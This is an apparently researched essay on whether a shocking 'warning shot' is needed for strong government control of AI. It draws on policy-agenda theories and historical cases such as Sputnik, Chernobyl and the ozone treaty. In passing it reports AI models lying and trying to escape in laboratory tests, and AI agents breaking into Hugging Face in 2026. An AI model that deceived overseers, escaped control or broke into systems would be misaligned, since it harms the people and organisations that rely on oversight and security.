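NASA is harder to explain in this way. The old aeronautics committee gave it laboratories and staff, but a civilian space agency seems to have had little support in the administration before Sputnik, and in February 1958 Eisenhower still ranked military aims first. ARPA, too, was a quick response to rivalries among the services that Sputnik had made embarrassing. The launch more plausibly caused the creation of these two agencies than that of the missile programme. But the alarm did not help every proposal. The Gaither panel proposed its shelters when the alarm was at its height, and Eisenhower still turned them down.

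On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test. The test mattered far more to American safety than Sputnik did, but the announcement caused no comparable alarm. When members of Congress asked about the claim, the CIA could neither confirm nor deny it. Six weeks later the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, which foreigners could track for themselves. The launch largely settled what the announcement had not, whether the Soviets had such a rocket, at least for people without access to secret intelligence.

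Sputnik shocked Americans largely because it was Soviet. In September 1956, the Army's rocket team flew a version of its Redstone rocket that might have reached orbit with a live final stage, but the team used a dummy stage because the satellite project belonged to the Navy. If Eisenhower had let the Army launch a satellite first, the Soviet ICBM would have been just as dangerous and American missiles just as high a priority, but NASA and the education act might have come later or in another form.

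## Why some shocks change policy and others do not

The idea of a policy window comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who asked why some proposals reach the top of a government's agenda while equally good ones wait for years. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, drew on the "garbage can" model of 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to make decisions exist independently and combine unpredictably. An official may favour a solution for years before a problem arises that it could solve.

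Kingdon sorted this activity into three streams. In the problem stream, a condition becomes something officials think they should fix, because of a report, public complaints or a dramatic event. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often with no prospect of adoption. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who survey recent work on the theory, describe a policy window as an often fleeting opportunity to join the three streams. The people who join them are called "policy entrepreneurs".

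A shock draws attention to a problem, but it cannot produce a workable bill or a majority to pass it. After Sputnik, supporters of federal scholarships got their bill passed, but the Gaither panel did not get the fallout shelters it recommended. Multiple streams theory fits both outcomes a little too easily, because after any failure someone can say that one of the streams was missing. It makes a prediction only if someone assesses the proposals and the politics before the shock.

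### Four kinds of disaster

In *After Disaster*, the first full study of focusing events, Birkland (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the type of disaster mattered a great deal. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, public anger at the highly visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

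Attention to a problem rose with press coverage and the extent of the damage, according to Birkland's summary in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. But the internal politics of each field could still change the outcome substantially. His MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides compare congressional testimony on earthquakes and hurricanes. Witnesses talked mostly about disaster relief when a hearing dealt with a particular earthquake, and about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards when it did not. Hurricane witnesses talked about relief in both cases. So disasters drew attention to relief, and prevention was discussed mostly between disasters. That discussion was about earthquakes, the only one of the two fields with a prevention programme.

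Interest groups also fight over what an event means. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster. An environmental group may present a spill as proof that a whole industry is careless, while the company presents it as one crew's mistake.

About fifteen years later, in *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, Birkland criticised his early models for concentrating on the attributes of the event and leaving out the state of the policy and politics streams. In the argument about AI, people who expect a big enough shock to change everything are relying on the part of the theory that Birkland found incomplete.

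### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from policy changes and worked back to their causes. Their theory of punctuated equilibrium, published in 1993, holds that policies stay much the same for long periods and then change in bursts. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) looked for this pattern in the yearly percentage changes of American federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003. If officials had adjusted each budget in proportion to many separate pressures, the changes would have formed a bell curve. The real figures contain far more tiny changes and far more very large ones than a bell curve would.

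Jones and Baumgartner think the reason is attention. They simulated an official who watches five measures of a problem. When the official weighted all five equally, the responses came very close to a bell curve. When one measure got 80 per cent of the weight, small and extreme responses both became more common, as in the budgets. Real officials tend to fix on one measure and neglect the rest until they can no longer ignore them. American policymakers, for instance, had plenty of information about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until newspapers and television showed photographs.

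A bill in Congress has to get past committees, both chambers and the president, so opponents can usually stop a response to a weak signal of a problem. Once a signal is strong enough for supporters to overcome that opposition, other politicians join them, and the response may go further than the signal justified.

This theory is awkward for the missing-shock argument. Jones and Baumgartner accept that one can explain any single large change by pointing to an event, but they deny that events explain the overall pattern of bursts. If pressure has been building for years, a fairly modest event may set off a large change. However, they did not measure the signals reaching government, and their reasoning depends on the assumption that many signals added together would form a bell curve.

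Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, compared 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings between 1996 and 2006. They counted coverage of a subject as a "media storm" if it grew by at least 150 per cent in a week, took up at least a fifth of the front page, and stayed high for a week or more. An extra story led to a larger increase in hearings during a storm than at other times.

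Ordinary coverage also had an effect. When a subject's share of the front page rose by one percentage point, its share of hearings rose by roughly 0.4 of a point. A strict threshold model is therefore too simple, because Congress doesn't ignore everything below the threshold. But a hearing may not lead to a law, and the study excluded defence, foreign trade and international affairs, the subjects under which Congress would discuss a rival's technology.

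### The same evidence, spread out or all at once

A toy model shows what a threshold does. Suppose an official thinks there is a one in ten chance that a technology is gravely dangerous, which means odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable that evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. An ideal reasoner multiplies the odds by the ratio:

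new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Ten independent signals, each with a ratio of 1.5, multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This raises the odds to about 6.4 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent. One signal with a ratio of about 58 has the same effect. The ten signals must be independent, because ten newspapers repeating one report count as one signal.

Since ratios multiply, their logarithms add. We can therefore measure a signal's size by the logarithm of its ratio, scaled so that a ratio of 1.5 has size 1 and the large signal has size 10. Suppose the official notices only signals above size 3.

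| Official | Belief after ten signals of size 1 | Belief after one signal of size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything | 86 per cent, in small steps | 86 per cent, at once |
| Ignores signals of size 3 or less | 10 per cent, no change | 86 per cent, at once |
| Ignores them until the unused total passes 3 | 36 per cent after the fourth, 74 per cent after the eighth | 86 per cent, at once |

The last official behaves most like the simulation that Jones and Baumgartner ran, in which unanswered signals build up and add to later ones. Such an official responds to gradual evidence late and in jumps. In the simulation, the built-up pressure can also disappear if a signal in the other direction arrives before a response. Most issues never reach what *Explaining Punctuations* (2013), a conference paper in the same tradition, calls a "threshold of urgency".

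A shock has an advantage partly because it draws attention and partly because it changes what people know about each other. It does not give them more evidence in total, since the two columns are equal in that respect. An official who reads a classified report may be convinced without knowing whether colleagues are. After a public shock, every official knows that the others saw it.

This shared knowledge matters because few politicians want to act alone. In a group of ten legislators who privately favour a bill, the first might back it alone, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten back it. If the second legislator waits for two others instead of one, only the first ever backs it, even though no one's view of the danger has changed. A public shock can get a stalled group moving because it gives several members a reason to speak up on the same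 day.

The model may also explain why Roosevelt needed no shock to start the bomb programme. He had to coordinate only a few men, whose paid experts kept watching the small signals. A law that needs several hundred votes is much harder to pass without a shock.

### Reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. A presidential commission investigated, regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012.

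The Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 spread fallout across Europe. Within five months, governments had agreed two treaties, one requiring states to warn each other of accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. They could move this fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had the necessary experts and included the Soviet Union. The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 got the same top severity rating but led to no new treaty of this kind, only a non-binding action plan.

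*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), published by CNAS, a Washington security think tank, reports a statistical association between Three Mile Island and a 72 per cent decline in reactor construction worldwide. It also reports that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the accidents. American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed and building costs rose, and high interest rates then made the decline worse. Comparing the years before and after 1979 will wrongly attribute some of this decline to Three Mile Island. The two percentages also measure different things, the amount of construction and the chance that a country builds at all, so one cannot add them together. National responses also varied: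 France went on building reactors after Chernobyl, while Germany shut all 17 of its reactors after Fukushima.

Public opinion also turned against nuclear power. CNAS reports that more than half of Americans supported expanding it in the early 1970s and nearly two-thirds opposed expansion by 1984. The accidents contributed to a retreat from the technology, but they did not lead the American government to take over the industry, make reactor design secret or start a crash programme.

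### An attack and a pandemic

The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought a much stronger response from the American government. Congress passed new surveillance powers within seven weeks. In November it created a federal agency to screen airline passengers, a job that private contractors had done until then. The state took over a private activity after a shock, but it took over only the screening and left the airlines in private hands.

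The September 11 attacks changed what Americans believed about an enemy's intentions, but they demonstrated no new technology, since airliners and hijacking were already familiar. This supports the conclusion from the wartime bomb programme that an emergency can produce state control without a demonstration event.

The attacks also show that the response to a shock can have little to do with its cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book calling for a halt to frontier AI development, points out that the United States went on to topple the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse. At home, preparations for natural disasters suffered as the government shifted its focus towards terrorism. According to Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland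 attributes part of the failure after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 to this shift.

Covid-19 killed at least 15 million people by common estimates of excess deaths. Governments closed schools and borders and paid for vaccines on the scale of a crash programme, but they did much less to prevent the next pandemic. Experts had worried for years about laboratories that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and nobody has settled whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Yet *If Anyone Builds It* reported in August 2025 that such research continued largely unfettered around the world, although the American government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

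World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of talks. The United States is not part of it, and it has no direct means of enforcement. It also left open how countries will share samples of dangerous pathogens. The dispute over the origin of the COVID-19 virus made cooperation harder, whereas after Chernobyl the source of the fallout was clear.

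### Action without a disaster

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna, two months before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits in 1987, and governments have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

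The ozone hole can fairly count as a shock. Its discovery was a surprise and made the danger seem urgent, after the chemical industry had held off further regulation for about a decade. But people could detect the hole only with scientific instruments, and it had caused no disaster. The American ban and the Vienna treaty also came before the discovery.

Other conditions were unusually favourable to a treaty. A few large companies made most CFCs, and DuPont, the leading producer, expected to profit from substitutes. The United Nations Environment Programme had already brought governments together. The Reagan administration, which normally disliked regulation, came to support a strong treaty. In Kingdon's terms, the policy and politics streams were ready, so a fairly weak signal was enough to produce an agreement.

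The ozone case counts against the idea that governments never act strongly without a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about nuclear-style control, because governments were getting rid of a technology and did not want to own it.

### Counting the shocks that nothing followed

Hiroshima and Sputnik are famous largely because of what governments did afterwards. Studying only such cases is what statisticians call selection on the outcome. Someone who does this will find a shock before every big response and may conclude that shocks cause big responses.

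Suppose there are 20 serious accidents and four of them lead to major laws. A researcher who studies only those four laws will find that an accident preceded every one, and may miss that only one accident in five led to a law. That rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often governments pass such laws in years without an accident. If they do so in one such year in five, the accidents may have had no effect.

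The term "focusing event" can hide the same error, because an event that doesn't move an issue up the agenda doesn't count as one. Researchers can avoid this by starting with "potential" focusing events, chosen for how sudden and harmful they were, regardless of what followed.

The reactor accidents, the attacks and the pandemic are also a poor sample. People remember them because they were enormous, and a fair list would include many smaller events that almost nobody recalls. The remembered cases show that a huge shock can fail to produce the response experts expected, but we cannot use them to estimate how often this happens.

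### An accident or a rival's success

The cases also differ in how the shock changed people's view of the technology. An accident makes a technology look more dangerous to its owner, who can respond by adding safety rules or using it less. A rival's success makes the technology look more useful and going without it look riskier. The Soviet atomic test, Sputnik and Gagarin's flight all led the United States to expand its own nuclear or space programs, whereas many countries cut back on nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

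This helps explain why reactor accidents did not bring nuclear-style control. Crash funding and denying the technology to others make sense when a government wants to win a race, but an accident tends to increase pressure for openness. After Chernobyl, governments promised to tell each other about accidents, and nuclear operators began to inspect each other's plants. The AI executive whom Stuart Russell quoted was hoping for regulation, which this record suggests is more likely than nuclear-style control.

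A disaster does not always stop a program, and a rival's success does not always start a race. In January 1967 a fire killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 during a ground test. NASA found the probable causes, redesigned the spacecraft and landed people on the Moon two and a half years later. The program continued because the country still wanted to win the race to the Moon. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, although Soviet and Anglo-French ones had already flown. A rival's success seems to start a race mainly when officials think that falling behind would endanger the country or its standing.

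An AI incident could be both an accident and a demonstration of capability, as it was when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. One official could see the break-in as a reason to slow down, and another could see it as a reason to get ahead of China.

### Whether to wait for a warning shot

People who work on AI governance disagree about how much to expect from a warning shot. Several have tried to list what an effective one would need. It would have to be sudden and surprising, come early enough for governments to act, and be felt by people in their own lives. People would also have to blame AI and conclude that developers should hold back, and someone would need to have a workable response ready. An international agreement would require more, such as harm in several countries and an institution that rival powers already trust.

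Some likely disasters do badly on these tests. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, investigators might never find out. Scientists still disagree about where the 1918 influenza began, and the chat records that could prove AI's role might be incomplete or missing. Governments might also respond to the outbreak by buying more AI to develop vaccines. If AI performed impressively in battle, generals would probably want more of it.

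The public reaction to a cyberattack depends heavily on what people feel. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, reached only its billing systems, but the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol. The Colonial attack got far more attention, although the Ukrainian one was technically more serious. Even when a cyberattack gets attention, the usual remedy is better defence, and AI companies can argue that defenders need their models.

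Lists of conditions can make success look less likely than it is. If a warning shot must meet eight conditions, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of being met, all eight will be met only about 6 per cent of the time. But the conditions are not independent. A sudden disaster that people feel is also more likely to surprise them and to draw politicians who have a bill ready. A shock can also succeed without meeting every condition. Sputnik changed policy even though it hurt nobody and made Americans want more rockets.

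*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a clear warning shot is unlikely. AI models had already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each new incident is only slightly worse than the last, so people get used to them. It also argues that a superintelligent AI would leave no survivors to learn from its attack, so any useful warning must come from a weaker system. Companies could then blame the person who misused that system, or say that a smarter model would have refused.

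The page gives a good account of how people could explain away a disaster, but it does not show that they would. Its evidence of indifference also dates from August 2025, before the incidents of 2026. The page does leave a role for shocks, citing the Iraq war as evidence that politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence if enough of them already wanted to. It concludes that people should prepare now.

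Others argue that a disaster isn't necessary, because most people already care about dangers of this kind and just haven't been paying attention. Public concern grew quickly in 2026, and job losses could create political pressure even if no AI escapes control. A public statement by experts, or an incident that hurts nobody, could then be enough to change policy.

The threshold model partly supports this reply. If a shock helps mainly by attracting attention, other things can do that too, and a hearing or a joint letter can also show politicians that their colleagues share their worry. Governments acted on calculations when they agreed to the ozone treaty and when they started the wartime bomb programme. But Roosevelt had few people to persuade, and DuPont had substitutes to sell. A company forced to stop training its best AI model would lose a great deal and have good reason to fight the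 decision in public.

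## AI's gradual and commercial progress, 2016–2025

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. By the end of 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using AI to write, answer questions and program computers. The American government had not taken over any leading AI developer, and Congress had not made the design of those developers' models secret. One explanation is that AI advanced too gradually, and in too commercial a form, to alarm the people who could have taken these steps. The evidence is better for some parts of this explanation than for others.

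### How gradual progress might dull a response

AI companies released new models often, and each was a modest improvement on the last. This was partly deliberate. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to very powerful AI was better than a sudden one because it would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company came to regard its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as too cautious. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputes this and says the company was already releasing GPT-2 gradually. Either way, developers have some control over how abrupt progress looks to outsiders, much as Truman had some control over when Americans learned of the Soviet test.

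OpenAI expected gradual release to help governments prepare, but according to the missing-shock argument, it made them complacent. Both could be true if officials learn more about AI from gradual release but feel less urgency.

Measured AI progress was fast and accelerating, but without a sudden leap. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines more than 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. According to Epoch, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts growth after April 2024 at about 15 points a year, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. Few people would find a graph of such progress alarming. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, says it looks like a bunch of lines going up, but he feels vertigo because he knows what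 lies behind them, and he lists what AI systems have achieved over the years to convey this.

METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can finish half the time, counted by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. At that rate the length grows more than a thousandfold in six years. But a company that released a model every three months would improve on its last one by only about a third:

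2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35

An official who ignores small signals, as in the threshold model, could miss every one of these releases.

Most people also met AI as a product. ChatGPT arrived as a free chat window that could help with homework. Loeber notes in *Nobody's Thinking Enough About AI* that the window still feels the same to consumers, who soon take for granted what amazed them. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote approvingly in *The Gentle Singularity* that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", and that people who live through such change will probably find it impressive but manageable.

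Psychologists have found a similar effect with climate change. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake froze each winter, judged the impact of warming to be moderately greater than those who saw average temperatures did. The experiments support the claim that smooth change looks smaller than it is, but they did not test whether governments do less as a result.

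AI could also do harm without making news. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that near misses rarely reach national headlines, and that job losses may build up too gradually to attract attention until they are very large.

Commercial interests are the last link. When the American government took legal ownership of atomic energy in 1946, no private investors held shares in plutonium. By 2025 a takeover of AI would have hurt its users, its investors and the many firms that had built products on it. Singh adds that slowing down does immediate harm that people can easily blame on someone. This link doesn't depend on people getting used to AI, and it would still hold after a shock. Anyone who relies on it is arguing that private money protects AI from the state, which is a rival explanation.

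### AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Commentators have announced a "Sputnik moment" for AI several times. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol had a huge television audience in East Asia, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment. Within days of the match, South Korea's president promised about $860 million for AI over five years, though it was unclear how much of this was new money. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The matches may have sped up the plan. But Chinese officials had also seen the White House publish an AI research strategy in October 2016, so the timing alone does not show how much the matches mattered.

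The Chinese plan alarmed some Americans, although it demonstrated no capability. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and in February 2019 Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI.

The US government took modest steps on AI. The Palladium opinion article *America Needs a More Ambitious AI Strategy* (2019) criticized the White House's AI website for merely collecting the plans of separate agencies. Senator Chuck Schumer had proposed $100 billion for AI research, which would have qualified as crash funding if Congress had provided it quickly. According to Transformer, the Defense Department requested about $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024.

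Companies also used the Chinese plan to argue for less government intervention. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on innovations such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. After Sputnik, people who feared the Soviet Union had mostly asked the government to do more. Fear of China could push AI policy towards denying China the technology or towards leaving American firms alone.

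OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, and they could test it themselves. Few Americans had seen either Sputnik satellite about two months after its launch. But ChatGPT came from an American company, so it gave Washington no reason to fear that a rival was ahead.

The governments that responded mostly used ordinary regulation. Italy's privacy authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 under data protection law. That July, seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and in October President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report on their training and tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) observe in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that aviation and drug companies already face similar duties. The legal basis was more unusual, because Biden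 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek said it had trained its models cheaply, and it let anyone download them. A week later its app led Apple's American download chart, and the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Several states and federal agencies banned the app from official devices, and in July the administration published an AI plan that favoured faster building and fewer rules.

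Unlike ChatGPT, DeepSeek's models came from a foreign rival, but DeepSeek had only caught up with American companies, not overtaken them. Leicht describes the alarm as a self-reinforcing media reaction to a fairly marginal technical event. The Hill's *American AI has reached its Sputnik moment* had already applied the phrase to a DeepSeek model during the presidential transition. Siskind (2026), in *China's Sputnik moment*, was still applying it to Chinese models in July 2026, eighteen months after R1, which suggests that R1 did not affect Washington as Sputnik had.

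### Controls that came before ChatGPT

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, as well as the help Americans could give to China's advanced chip factories. These rules denied technology to others, which is one of the four marks of nuclear-style control. They came 54 days before ChatGPT's release, when few people outside the industry had used a large language model.

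In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in computing technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. He treated computing power as a matter of national security without pointing to any single event.

In July 2022, specialists found that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, was making more advanced chips than they had expected. The discovery may have added urgency to the rule, but it does not fit the definition of a demonstration event because only experts could interpret the evidence. The rule also covered supercomputers used to design weapons, so frontier AI was only one of the concerns behind it.

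Like the early bomb programme, the export controls needed few people's consent. The Commerce Department already had the legal power to restrict exports, so Congress did not have to vote. Gradual progress may well be a bigger obstacle to a government takeover of AI companies, because that would need a new law.

The department tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024. Its most ambitious rule came out in mid-January 2025, a week before R1. It would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, to export the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

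After the alarm over DeepSeek, the United States both tightened and loosened its export controls on China. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and that summer it agreed to let sales resume. In December Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. The United States imposed its strongest denial measures before the most Sputnik-like event of the period and relaxed several of them afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a rival's success is sufficient for control, though the change of president is a more obvious cause of the relaxation than DeepSeek.

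### How American officials and experts described AI

Securitization also depends on what people claim and accept, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the claims. They selected 25 American texts on AI and security from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They used text-analysis software to mark passages with 30 codes, such as "threat" and "regulation". They drew the first codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

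They distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security matter. In threat-based language, a named enemy endangers something's survival, and that danger justifies exceptional measures. In risk-based language, the danger is a possible future harm with no clear enemy, and the response is precaution and regulation. Two of the texts used neither and treated AI as a matter of normal politics.

| Share of codes in the text | Biden's order, 2023 | Security commission's report, 2019 |
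|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60 per cent | 10.67 per cent |
| Regulation | 20.32 per cent | 3.34 per cent |

The security commission also mentioned China 696 times. Technical experts more often said that AI threatened humanity as a whole. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This was a macrosecuritizing move made without a disaster to cite. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was an exception because he wrote mainly about a Chinese threat to the free world.

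The dates fit poorly with the gradualness explanation. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, most of the threat-based government texts come from Trump's first term, before ChatGPT was released. The main presidential text after ChatGPT used the milder language of risk. If officials had been waiting for a display of capability before calling AI a threat, the threat language should have come mostly after ChatGPT. The study cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of the change of president, and its finding about party is inconclusive because there are few texts.

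The researchers chose government texts because they discussed AI in connection with security or risk, so the counts cannot show how common such talk was. Nor can word counts show whether Congress or the public accepted the securitizing moves in those texts. The study supports the narrower conclusion that Americans in authority were presenting AI as a security threat years before the public had a chatbot.

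### Manhattan Project language and the money behind it

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) also quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" during a February 2025 visit to Oak Ridge, where the government had once enriched uranium.

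The commission's proposal resembled the original less than its name suggested. The commission asked Congress to provide long-term contracts and funding to leading AI and data-centre companies, without changing who owned them. Congress did not create the programme.

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. Because an executive order cannot appropriate money, the mission depended on funds that Congress had already provided or might provide later. In December the department announced a little over $320 million for related work, a small fraction of what the Manhattan Project had cost. Genesis was a research programme in government laboratories, with the companies that built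 frontier models as partners.

Private spending was far larger than these sums. At a White House event in January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years. Hospodářské noviny's *Čína v AI dohání Ameriku*, a Czech opinion article, puts the capital of a few of the largest private AI players above 2 per cent of American GDP, while Apollo at its height accounted for less than 1 per cent. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a stock of capital and the second is annual spending. Even so, a government crash programme would have had to compete with firms already spending more than most governments could.

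At the end of 2025, as in 2023, denial to others was the only one of the four marks clearly in place, and Trump was loosening it.

### Other reasons for the weak response

Private capital explains the lack of crash government funding better than AI's gradual progress does. The state had to pay for a uranium plant in 1942 because no company would have, whereas companies in 2025 were eager to pay for AI. The government spent public money where private money fell short. In 2022, for example, Congress provided $39 billion in grants for American chip factories. *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, predicts that if companies could not sell their best models, investors would stop funding them and the security state would probably take over top-tier AI.

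The absence of a war also helps explain why AI was not securitized as nuclear technology was. Competition with China was serious enough to justify export controls but did not suspend ordinary politics. Unlike the pace of technical progress, war can also account for the securitization of the bomb programme.

Because AI has general uses, governments have a reason to control only parts of it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that most uses of AI are likely to be commercial or non-weapons military ones, and that AI is harder to keep from others than nuclear technology. The chip rules fit this pattern, because they restricted one input and largely spared ordinary consumer electronics. China's government could take over an AI company without facing an opposition in parliament, yet it left firms such as DeepSeek to build leading models.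 American politics cannot explain that restraint, which suggests an economic reason for it.

The Trump administration's opposition to regulation explains some of what happened in 2025, including the end of the reporting duties Biden had imposed. It does not explain the earlier period, because Biden was willing to regulate AI and still did not try to nationalize it. A government can also oppose regulation and still accept state ownership. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, using money that Congress had mostly meant as grants.

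Experts also disagreed about the danger. Bhide (2024) argues that technologies evolve through a long process that involves many participants and that nobody can command, so AI is more like telephones or vaccines than nuclear weapons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replies to a critic who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify restricting what companies can release. Physicists also disagreed about the bomb in 1940, but over its critical mass, which two committees could calculate independently. The dispute about AI is partly over how society will use it, which cannot be calculated.

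Finally, AI may have no threshold that outsiders can observe. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, doubts that anything like the filters that caught traces of the Soviet test will detect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field. It expects governments to recognize superintelligence slowly and in stages, and thinks rivals may misjudge each other's progress. This problem is separate from gradualness, because even a sudden improvement inside a company could go unnoticed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also lists AI being digital and hard to detect among the differences scholars see between AI and nuclear technology.

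The strongest evidence that AI's gradual progress has held off state control would be a sudden public display of AI that led to such control while all these other conditions stayed the same. Different evidence would support each rival explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over gradualness |
|---|---|
| Private capital | Investment collapses and the state starts paying, with no new display of capability |
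| No war | A military crisis with China brings state control before any AI shock |
| General-purpose use | A shock leads to limits on one dangerous use or input, and the rest stays on sale |
| An administration opposed to regulation | A new president imposes control while AI improves at its old pace |
| Expert disagreement | Independent reviews agree on a grave danger, and the government acts on them |
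| No observable threshold | Officials adopt a trusted test, a model crosses the line, and they act before the public sees anything |

Some of this evidence may never be free of other influences, because a war would also change who was in office, how much capital was available and how closely experts worked with the state. The record to 2025 does count against one strong version of the gradualness explanation, because governments that all saw the same gradual progress responded differently. The EU passed a broad AI law in 2024, China required many public AI services to register with the state, and the United States did neither. Gradual progress may still be one reason why none of them went as far as nuclear-style control.

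### Control in small steps

Gradual progress in AI might also lead governments to take control gradually. In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers predicted that the US government would add controls on AI companies one at a time as its security worries grew, rather than nationalize them all at once. They called this "soft nationalization" and described thirteen groups of measures, including closer oversight, limits on customers, security rules for staff and the purchase of shares. They thought outright ownership was unlikely because AI companies were so large and so entangled with the rest of the economy, and that the government could get the control it wanted without it.

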